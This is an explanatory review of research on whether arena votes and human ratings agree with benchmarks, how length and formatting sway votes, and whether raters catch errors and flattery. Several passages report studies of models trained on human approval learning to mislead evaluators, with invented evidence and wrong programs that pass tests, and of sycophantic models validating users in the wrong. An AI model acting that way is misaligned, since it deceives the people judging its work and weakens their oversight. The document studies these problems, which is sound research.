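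Five kinds of human judgement did not generally improve as benchmark scores rose. On safety and on two sets of prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, annotators tended to judge models with higher benchmark scores less favourably. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead astray, or that existing safety benchmarks may not be very good. Judgements of language assistance (such as making a sentence friendlier) and open question answering had no clear relation to scores on most benchmarks. The result for open question answering surprised the researchers because some of their benchmarks consist of such questions.

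They also tried to predict the human scores from about 150 benchmark results. They fitted a linear formula to three of the four models and used it to predict the fourth model's scores, then repeated this, leaving out each model in turn. Most predictions were close to the real scores.

These results, however, come from only four models, which are four sizes of the same model. Any two measures that improve with size will correlate. A formula based only on size might predict the missing Llama quite well, so the successful predictions don't show that the benchmarks contain finer information about people's preferences. With four models, a Pearson correlation has to reach 0.95 to pass the usual test of significance. If the benchmarks and the annotators had ranked the models independently at random, about 370 of the 8,800 pairings of benchmark and category would still have matched perfectly.

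A table of correlations over four models can never have more than three underlying dimensions, whatever the data. Schaeffer and colleagues found that three dimensions account for their whole table, and they interpret these as general ability plus subtler factors, but the result is purely a product of the small number of models.

The 2,104 annotators made each model's human score precise, but the study included few models. It is good evidence that benchmark scores and human preferences both distinguish a 7-billion-parameter Llama from a 70-billion-parameter one. It can't show which benchmark would best predict people's choice between two rival models, and the researchers caution against reading too much into the predictions.

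### Estonian, voice and search

*Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (Lillepalu and Alumäe, 2025) covered a more varied set of models. The researchers built seven tests from Estonian sources and asked people to compare 12 models' answers to 57 open-ended questions. The Pearson correlation between test scores and people's choices was 0.86 for school exam questions and 0.80 for finding the word that fits a definition, but only 0.48 for correcting grammar and 0.44 for summarising news. The summarisation score measures how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person, and the researchers suspect that it misses real differences in quality.

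When the 12 models are ranked by their average published test score, the rank correlation with the human ranking is about 0.78. The biggest disagreement involved Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small open model from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Gemma scored 76% on the exams, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, and put 41% of phrases into the right grammatical case, compared with 95%. Yet Gemma had a higher win score with human raters, at 0.64 compared with 0.55.

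Agreement also depends on whether a benchmark was written in the language it tests or translated into it. Lillepalu and Alumäe cite Korean research in which a benchmark written for Korean had a rank correlation of 0.94 with human rankings, compared with 0.86 for a translation of MMLU.

In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) asked people to talk to one of seven voice assistant models for ten minutes and rate their satisfaction on a six-point scale, rather than choose between two answers. The 776 ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the models' average score on 40 audio tasks, but with only seven models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.98. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first on the benchmark but second with users, and a version of GPT-4o-mini ranked fifth on the benchmark but third with users.

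Gan and colleagues then fitted a formula that weights individual test items to predict satisfaction, and reached a correlation of 0.98 with just 100 items. They acknowledge that this figure is inflated, because in each round they fitted the formula to six of the seven models but calculated the correlation over all seven.

Benchmarks for AI agents that search the web have agreed less well with human preferences. *DR-Arena* (2026) reports that two fixed benchmarks of research ability correlated negatively with the votes in Arena's search rankings. Its own automated test had a rank correlation of 0.94 over six models, which means that one pair of neighbouring models swapped places. The Pearson correlation was 0.74, so the test reproduced the order of the models better than the size of the gaps between them.

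### Reweighting a benchmark to match preferences

If some questions track preferences and others don't, a benchmark might agree better with people if the useful questions counted for more. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tested this with results from more than 4,000 open models on about 21,000 questions. Their method gives every question a weight, and a model's score is the weighted sum of its results. A program then adjusts the weights. For each pair of models in which the first should rank higher, it tries to reduce the penalty

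log(1 + e^(−(s₁ − s₂)))

where s₁ and s₂ are the two models' scores. The penalty is large when the order is wrong and close to zero when the right model is well ahead. It is the same quantity that a Bradley-Terry fit minimises, except that here the scores have to come from test results.

Gutierrez and colleagues got the target rankings from *reward models*, which are trained to score answers as a rater would, rather than directly from people. The reward models scored every model's answers to a separate set of 541 prompts. There were two sets of training data for the reward models, one of human ratings of helpfulness and the other of preferences from GPT-4.

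They set the weights for the benchmark questions using smaller models and tested them on larger ones. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the plain average of the benchmarks had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with one reward model's helpfulness ranking. The best single task reached 0.49, and the reweighted questions reached 0.71. With a different reward model, reweighting reached only 0.33. Reweighting worked badly where the original benchmarks had almost no relation to the target, so it depends on the questions already containing some relevant signal.

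It also takes a lot of data. Gutierrez and colleagues needed around 1,000 models and 5,000 questions for good results. Some groups of about 20 models would have been enough, but the researchers could identify those groups only afterwards, by checking which had worked. They also haven't shown that the new weights match human votes. A reward model's scores may be biased in ways that human votes are not, and a benchmark fitted to those scores would have the same biases.

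The table below compares the main results. Spearman and Pearson correlations are not interchangeable, and correlations tend to be higher in studies whose models vary widely in ability than in studies of closely matched models.

| Study | Models | Who judged | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Lag* | 53 | Arena voters | Epoch Capabilities Index | 0.92 (Spearman) |
| *AI Revealed Preferences* | 20 | Arena voters | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 0.75 (Spearman) |
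| Lillepalu and Alumäe | 12 | Estonian raters | Seven Estonian tests | 0.44 to 0.86 (Pearson) |
| Huang, Wang and colleagues | 10, from one base | Conference and online visitors | Twelve benchmarks combined | 0.73 (Spearman) |
| Gan and colleagues | 7 | US voice users | 40 audio tasks | 0.85 (Pearson) |
| *DR-Arena* | 6 | Arena's search voters | Its own automated test | 0.94 (Spearman) |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | 4, from one family | 2,104 paid annotators | 160 benchmarks | Mostly high, negative for safety |
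| Gutierrez and colleagues | Open models of 70B parameters or more | A reward model | Five benchmarks | 0.15, or 0.71 after reweighting (Spearman) |

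## How much do length and formatting sway the vote?

Arena voters tend to choose the longer of two answers, and the one with more headings, lists and bold text. The effect on a single vote is fairly small, but it can move a model dozens of places in a ranking where adjacent models are only a point or two apart. Many arenas adjust for it with *style control*, which estimates how people would vote if both answers had the same length and formatting. Researchers disagree about whether the adjustment removes a bias or discounts some of what makes an answer good.

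### How style control works

Style control adds a few variables to the Bradley-Terry regression. LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced it there in August 2024 and described the method in *Does style matter?* (2024).

For each battle, a program counts four things in each answer: tokens (the word pieces in which models process text), headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it takes the difference between the two answers and divides it by their sum. If A's answer has 300 tokens and B's has 100, the result is 200/400, or 0.5. Because of this division, 20 extra tokens count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520. The program then rescales the results so that 1 means one standard deviation, a typical size for the difference between two answers. If z is the rescaled difference, the Bradley-Terry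 formula becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a − γz))

where γ is the effect of the style feature. Each feature has its own γ, which is the same for every model. The regression finds the γs and the models' scores together, and the scores a and b are now the style-controlled ratings.

LMSYS found a γ of 0.249 for length, which means that an answer longer by one standard deviation has 1.28 times the odds of winning, equivalent to 43 rating points. If A beats B in 60% of votes, a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are usually one standard deviation longer, length accounts for 43 of those points. A's style-controlled lead is the remaining 27 points, so A would be expected to win 54% of the time if the answers were equally long.

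The regression can separate a preference for long answers from a preference for A only because the difference in length between A's and B's answers varies. If A's answers were always longer by the same amount, the votes between the two would fit either explanation equally well. The informative battles are those in which A's answer was unusually short or B's was unusually long.

LMSYS found much smaller effects for formatting than for length, with coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. The coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 when length was left out of the regression, so most of the apparent preference for lists overlapped with the effect of length. After adjusting for length and formatting, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

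### Where arenas use it

In 2025, Arena extended the method to emoji and tone, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. When Arena also controlled for these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

Arena appears to have made style control the default on most of its leaderboards by August 2025, judging by an exception it announced that month for its search leaderboard. It had noticed that style affected votes differently for models that search the web, so it returned that leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry method while it investigated. In July 2026 it was publishing text rankings both with and without style control.

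Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations, runs an arena that occasionally interrupts users' chats to offer them a second model's answer. According to the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These raw figures partly reflect which models write long answers. With style control, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to fourth.

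Scale AI also controls for loading time, and found that people preferred answers that took longer to arrive. It suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, or that the regression has missed some other difference between the answers. If slower models use the extra time for reasoning that improves their answers, controlling for loading time penalises them for it. The same problem arises when controlling for length and formatting.

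### 137,113 French votes

The most detailed study of style in an arena uses votes from compar:IA, the French government's site. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed formatting in 137,113 votes on 116 models, leaving out ties. They measured only the text on the screen when the user voted. They then added length and several language features, such as readability and sentence length, to the analysis for the 127,092 votes with complete measurements.

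The table shows how much a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature raised the odds of winning, after accounting for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
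| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

These percentages are changes in odds, and the chance of winning changes by less. Between two otherwise equal models, a 19% rise in the odds raises the chance of winning from 50% to 54.3%, and an 11% rise raises it to 52.6%. But an 11% rise is still worth 18 rating points, so a model that consistently used that much more bold text than its rivals could gain many places.

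The estimate for bold text falls from 27% to 11% because bold text, headers, lists and length tend to occur together. If a regression includes only one of them, its estimate also reflects the influence of the others, and even a regression that includes all of them may not separate their influences accurately. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore warn against reading any figure as the effect of adding that feature to an answer.

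The figure for length is probably too low for a similar reason. One of the language features in the regression is the share of an answer's words that are distinct, which has a strongly negative coefficient (−26.3%). Long answers repeat more words, so this share falls as length grows, and its coefficient probably reflects part of the preference for long answers. In LMSYS's analysis of Chatbot Arena, which used no such measure, length was by far the strongest feature.

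The vocabulary measure in the table avoids this problem. It is the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words, and it is almost unrelated to total length. Its association with winning remained positive when the researchers left out common function words (+11.7%) or capitalised words (+13.3%), so proper names don't explain it. It might still reflect specific, technical wording rather than good writing. The association appeared mainly among long answers. Extra length helped short answers far more than long ones (45% compared with 6%).

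Bold text made much less difference in longer conversations. In a version of the formatting analysis that limits the influence of extreme cases, it raised the odds by 30.1% when people voted after one exchange and by 7.4% when they voted after several. With length and language included, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The effect of vocabulary variety hardly changed, at 16.2% and 13.7%. Bold text may help people find the main points when they have little else to judge by, and matter less once they have seen how each model handles follow-up questions. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may differ from the rest or have different kinds of questions.

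Controlling for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. On 27 July 2026, the public compar:IA leaderboard, which has style control on by default, ranked GPT-5.3 first with the control on and 47th with it off. Mistral Medium 2508 ranked 28th with it on and second with it off.

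### Does the adjusted ranking match benchmarks better?

People may find a ranking that puts GPT-5.3 first more believable than one that puts it 47th because of what they already think of the model. For independent evidence, Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the compar:IA ranking with benchmarks. If formatting draws votes away from the more capable model, removing the effect of formatting should bring the ranking closer to benchmark results.

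| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Formatting controlled | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
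| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The rank correlation was lower with formatting control on all seven benchmarks, but every 95% interval for the difference includes zero. The seven comparisons also use the same rankings and many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. For the Epoch index, the change was −0.014, with an interval from −0.079 to +0.054. The data therefore fit a small improvement or a small loss, but make a large improvement unlikely. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium 2508 aren't among the 38 models, so the comparison can't show whether their big moves were justified.

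Zilinskas and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between how much formatting a model used and its raw rating. If more capable models also tend to format more, a pure bias towards formatting would push the ranking in the right direction by coincidence, and removing that bias would lower the ranking's correlation with benchmarks. The correlation with benchmarks might therefore drop whether formatting misleads voters or helps them, so more data would not show which it does.

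### Bias, or part of a good answer?

One view is that style distracts voters from substance. Liu (2026), in an independent analysis of about 98,000 Arena battles, calls the top of the leaderboard a "beauty pageant". Using only surface features, such as word count and bold text, a statistical model scored a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In battles between models with similar overall win rates, the figure was 58.5%, compared with 53% for a prediction based on which models were competing.

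The comparison in close battles shows less than it seems to. Liu selected pairs of models with nearly equal win rates, so knowing which models were competing could give almost no help in predicting the winner. The 58.5% shows that style is still associated with winning when the models are evenly matched overall. But evenly matched models don't write equally good answers to every prompt. If one answer covers three causes of a problem and the other covers one, the better answer will usually be longer and may well include a list.

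The other view is that this kind of structure is part of quality. Some compar:IA results fit this view well. Code blocks raised the odds of winning by 13% on coding prompts but lowered them by 6% on writing prompts, as we would expect if readers like formatting where it is useful. However, code blocks also went with wins on translation prompts, where their use is less obvious, and the researchers sorted prompts by simple keyword rules. Tone can also be what the user asked for. Arena found that very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

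Votes alone can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned the formatting at random. A model produces an answer's formatting and content together, and both depend on the prompt. Adjusting for each model's average strength doesn't account for differences in quality among that model's own answers. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

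Chat models also have distinctive formatting habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier could identify which chat model wrote an answer with 73% accuracy from its formatting marks alone, with every word replaced by "xxx". For base models, which have had no chat training, its accuracy was only 38.5%. Much of a model's formatting style therefore seems to come from chat training, which is also meant to make its answers more helpful.

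One partial remedy is to measure each answer's quality and include it in the regression. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) did this for accuracy in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, using a language model to score every answer in 128,317 Arena battles from 0 to 10. Accuracy had the largest effect overall. With style held equal, an answer that scored 7 beat one that scored 3 in 73% of votes. But an answer that scored 10 beat one that scored 7 in only 57% of votes, while an answer one standard deviation longer won 60% of votes at equal accuracy.

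Accuracy doesn't fully explain the preference for long answers. People may prefer them because they are more complete, since a short answer can be accurate and still leave out half of what the user needed. The accuracy scores are also imperfect, as a second model put about 81% of answers in the same band (low, middle or high).

Fradkin and colleagues also found that people's tastes differ widely. An answer with a table beat an otherwise identical one in 54% of votes, yet they estimate that 42% of users prefer no table. About 46% dislike emoji, but only 9% prefer shorter answers. Standard style control gives each feature a single coefficient for everyone, so it adjusts for the average taste but not for these differences.

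### Same content, different presentation

The obvious way to test whether formatting affects votes is to show people the same content presented in two ways. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for them in September 2026. The experiments so far have been small and have taken place outside the arenas.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite answers to increase one feature, such as length or list formatting, while changing as little else as possible. They showed 100 pairs per feature to paid raters, three per pair, and took the majority choice. The majority preferred the more structured version in most pairs, about as often as reward models did. In ordinary preference data, where content also varies, people chose the structured answer in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer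 was structured.

Structure therefore seems to win votes even when it brings no new information. Its link with human choices was stronger in the experiment than in the ordinary data, although one would expect differences in quality to inflate the link there. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters notice a feature more when it is the only thing that differs. However, across all five features (length, structure, jargon, vagueness and excessive agreement), the average correlation between having more of a feature and winning the human vote was slightly negative. The rewriting also didn't always keep the information the same. In the researchers' example of a lengthened answer, the long version adds that exercise sessions should last at least 30 minutes.

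A smaller test found a weaker effect. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared markdown (the marks that chat sites display as headings, bold text and lists) with plain prose in 30 pairs that had the same content. Two people, one of them Soumik, chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is consistent with anything from no preference to a fairly strong one. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs.

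Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only that formatting changes votes. Someone who prefers a list may have been misled by its tidy appearance, or may have found the answer easier to use. To tell which, researchers would have to measure what readers got from the answer, such as what they understood or whether they could judge if it was correct.

Some evidence suggests that length and structure affect people's judgements differently. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people explanations of different lengths for a model's answers and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The experiment used older models and measured confidence rather than votes, but an answer that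 people trust more will presumably win more often.

Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, of headings, emphasis and similar cues in teaching materials. On average, these cues helped people remember what they had learned and apply it. Arena users are choosing between answers rather than studying, so the result may not fully apply to them. Still, it's reasonable to suspect that padding misleads voters while clear structure often helps them. If so, a control that removes the effects of both corrects a bias but also takes away some of the credit that clear structure deserves.

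There is also a practical argument for style control, whoever is right. If longer answers win votes, developers can climb the raw ranking by making their models wordier, and style control removes most of that incentive. But it also shields a model whose answers really are too short from losing rank. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side, so that readers can at least see how much a model's position depends on its style.

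## Do raters notice errors, flattery and false confidence?

Raters catch many errors, but they miss more when an answer sounds confident, when they don't know the subject, or when they have only a few minutes. They also tend to prefer assistants that agree with them, although this preference is fairly weak in arena votes. Votes alone can't show any of this, because arenas don't record which answers were wrong. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that used an answer key or had experts check the answers carefully.

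### Copies of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the tuned models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made their own copies, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

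The copies scored no better than the untuned models they started from on the benchmarks MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions (a test of factual knowledge). On some tests, their scores fell as the researchers added more imitation data. The copies had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When asked how one machine learning method improves on another, one copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

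Being fooled only partly explains the crowd workers' votes, though. The copies followed instructions much better than the untuned models did, which those benchmarks barely measure, and "equal or better" includes ties. Gudibande and colleagues had also removed coding prompts because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, so the votes didn't cover coding, which the benchmarks tested.

### Confident answers

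Raters can miss errors when an answer sounds confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowd workers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves.

The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary answers, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowd workers thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones.

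A separate experiment with 900 answers tested which errors lowered overall quality scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered them the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect. The raters were paying attention, since they gave a lower rating to an answer to the wrong prompt more than 97% of the time. But they also marked such answers as less factual, although changing the prompt doesn't change whether a statement is true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and let it influence how they judge the details.

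Both 2023 studies used models that are now far out of date, and in the second the researchers used their own judgement as the standard. Later results are mixed. Steyvers and colleagues found that people had unearned confidence in answers with longer explanations, which is consistent with the 2023 findings. But in Fradkin and colleagues' analysis of Arena battles, accuracy had the largest effect on votes. Voters seem to respond both to accuracy and to features that only look like signs of it.

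### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations are a good test of whether raters notice errors, because a link looks the same whether or not the page behind it supports the claim. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web. They added the number of citations to the Bradley-Terry regression, as style control does with length. A typical difference in the number of citations raised the odds of winning by about 23%, equivalent to 36 rating points.

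For about 800 conversations, researchers had a language model read the cited pages and decide whether each page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no clear effect.

Voters may have been rewarding fuller answers rather than irrelevant links, because an answer that makes more claims usually has more citations of every kind. They also cared where the information came from. Answers that cited Wikipedia were more likely to lose, and Miroyan and colleagues suggest this is partly because Wikipedia is a poor source for current news. But users can see a site's name at a glance, whereas they have to open and read the page to check whether it supports the claim.

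### Models trained to win approval

Developers often train models to earn high scores from a reward model, which learns from human judgements. If raters overlook certain errors, this training might teach a model to make them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge answers that models produced before and after such training.

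In one task, a model answered questions about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people with experience of reading tasks had three minutes to decide which option was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, the model wrote programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers used two reward models for the story task, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one trained for the task. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

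| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models made more consistent arguments for wrong options and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless.

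Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training in the original study. The code cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. When they fixed these problems and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested the fixes in only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluation. In the programming set-up, the cuts affected only about a third of the prompts.

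The original results are therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive exists and has affected products tuned on user feedback. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The results are still good evidence about raters, because people with relevant experience and a bonus for being right accepted about half to two thirds of the wrong answers, however those answers came about.

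### Do people prefer agreement?

Sycophancy is harder to study than factual errors, because agreeing with someone is often the right response. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then used the features to predict which answer crowd workers had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors that an answer would be preferred. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

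The analysis didn't separate deserved agreement from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) separated them by having a language model judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. The table shows how often the more agreeable answer won minus how often it lost, in percentage points. HH-RLHF is the collection of crowd workers' judgements that Sharma and colleagues used, and Community Alignment has annotators in five countries.

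| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or personal, and contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or personal, and invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In about half of the answer pairs in Chatbot Arena, both answers were equally agreeable. In the rest, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time. This preference is modest and partly justified, since people should prefer an answer that confirms a true claim to one that disputes it.

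The 23.4-point gap for invalid moral claims is more worrying. It suggests that when users defend something they shouldn't have done, they often choose the answer that takes their side. However, the researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, so this one may have only slightly more than that, which would make the margin of error about 13 points. The comparison also doesn't control for length or general quality. The other two datasets show little or no such preference, perhaps because their annotators weren't asking about their own lives.

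Experiments support the idea that personal involvement matters. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic model or one willing to disagree. Those who talked to the sycophantic model trusted it more and rated its answers higher, by 9% according to the 2025 preprint. They were also more convinced afterwards that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends. The results were similar when other participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. So in those cases, people gave higher ratings to advice that most outsiders would call bad.

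People may also choose an assistant for reasons other than good advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them. These people tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose the other assistants to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

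Raters recognise heavy flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants read responses ranging from critical to extremely flattering. They noticed the flattery increasing, and in most conditions they found mildly supportive responses warmer than very flattering ones.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also found no benefit from extra flattery. They created several versions of GPT-5.4-mini by giving it different instructions, then had 200 people each discuss political topics with one version. They separately tested how often each version gave a correct final answer when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong one.

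| Version | Correct under pressure | Average respect rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | 3.66 |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | about 0.8 higher |
| Told to agree and validate | 8.7% | 4.47 |

Participants also found the accuracy-first version less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the default version, which had no special instructions. But they rated the very agreeable version no higher than the default, which already agreed with users a great deal. A developer who relied on these ratings would have a reason to make a model less blunt, but no reason to add more flattery.

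Naveed and Fain point out that this isn't evidence that people prefer wrong answers, because they measured accuracy and ratings on different tasks, and the accuracy-first version may have been colder in tone as well as more likely to disagree. In a second experiment, 198 people got feedback on emails, and their final drafts were about equally good whichever version gave the feedback.

### Experts and crowd workers

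If ordinary raters miss errors, one remedy is to ask experts. The two groups can reach different conclusions, but part of the disagreement is noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days. They chose the same answer in 73.9% of cases where they had strongly preferred it the first time, and in 58.6% of cases where they had only slightly preferred it.

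In a check that Miroyan and colleagues ran on Search Arena, three experts reviewed 100 votes and agreed with the user 68% of the time, leaving out ties. That rate is better than it sounds, because the repeat raters agreed with themselves about as often, and the experts didn't know what each user had wanted.

Crowd workers also disagree a lot with one another. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 of them rated 900 assistant responses. Their agreement averaged 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers suspect that the raters lacked knowledge or time.

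On some tasks, the crowd's average doesn't match expert judgement either. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares crowd and expert ratings of summaries. Their agreement on consistency, meaning whether a summary's facts match its source, was −0.35, which is worse than chance. Some of the disagreement may come from how the two groups used the scale, since the crowd spread its scores more evenly. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of how people classify texts, crowd workers agreed less with the researchers' human coders than language models did.

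Machine translation had the same problem earlier. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark the errors in translations from the best systems in a 2020 competition. The resulting ranking differed substantially from the one based on crowd workers' scores, and clearly placed human translations above the machines'. Some automatic measures were more reliable than the crowd workers.

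Expertise may not explain the whole difference, because the professionals also marked specific errors and could see the entire document. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that someone who sees only isolated sentences can't detect errors that depend on the surrounding text, such as a name translated two different ways. It also warns that the studies supporting crowd ratings used older, weaker translation systems. The same concern applies to language models, because as they improve, obvious mistakes become rare and the remaining ones take more knowledge to find. A crowd that could rank the models of 2023 may therefore struggle to rank those of 2026.

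Experts also make mistakes. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) cites a review of 80 examples in which the three best automatic checks all disagreed with the human label on factual consistency. The human label was wrong in 35 of them. These were unusually hard cases, so the figure is a poor guide to experts' normal error rate.

### When preference tracks correctness

People are much better at finding errors when they have the means to check. For example, groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, produced the answer key for the story questions that Wen and colleagues used, so people can answer these questions well. But the evaluators had only three minutes, and the stories average about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

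Having the source material also seems to help raters identify the more correct answer. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters who compared answers alongside the source preferred the more correct one in 41 of the 57 cases (72%) where they had a preference. They saw no difference in another 39 cases. The sample is small, and a language model scored the correctness.

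Experts in their own field look for errors deliberately. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how researchers tested systems that answer questions about scholarly papers. One researcher checked the paper to see whether the system had used the right sections. Another spotted a contradiction because they knew two states the system had combined could not occur together. The study doesn't measure how many errors the experts missed.

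Sharma and colleagues found that crowd workers usually preferred a correction of a common misconception to a persuasive defence of it, even without internet access. The workers compared pairs of answers to 266 misconceptions, and a reward model had picked each defence from 4,096 attempts. They chose the correction less reliably for the harder misconceptions. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, which probably made it easier to accept a correction.

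A simple calculation shows how much noticing is enough. Suppose one answer is correct and the other is wrong. With probability d, a rater notices the error and votes for the correct answer. Otherwise she votes on style, and the wrong answer wins with probability s. The correct answer's share of the vote is then

d + (1 − d) × (1 − s)

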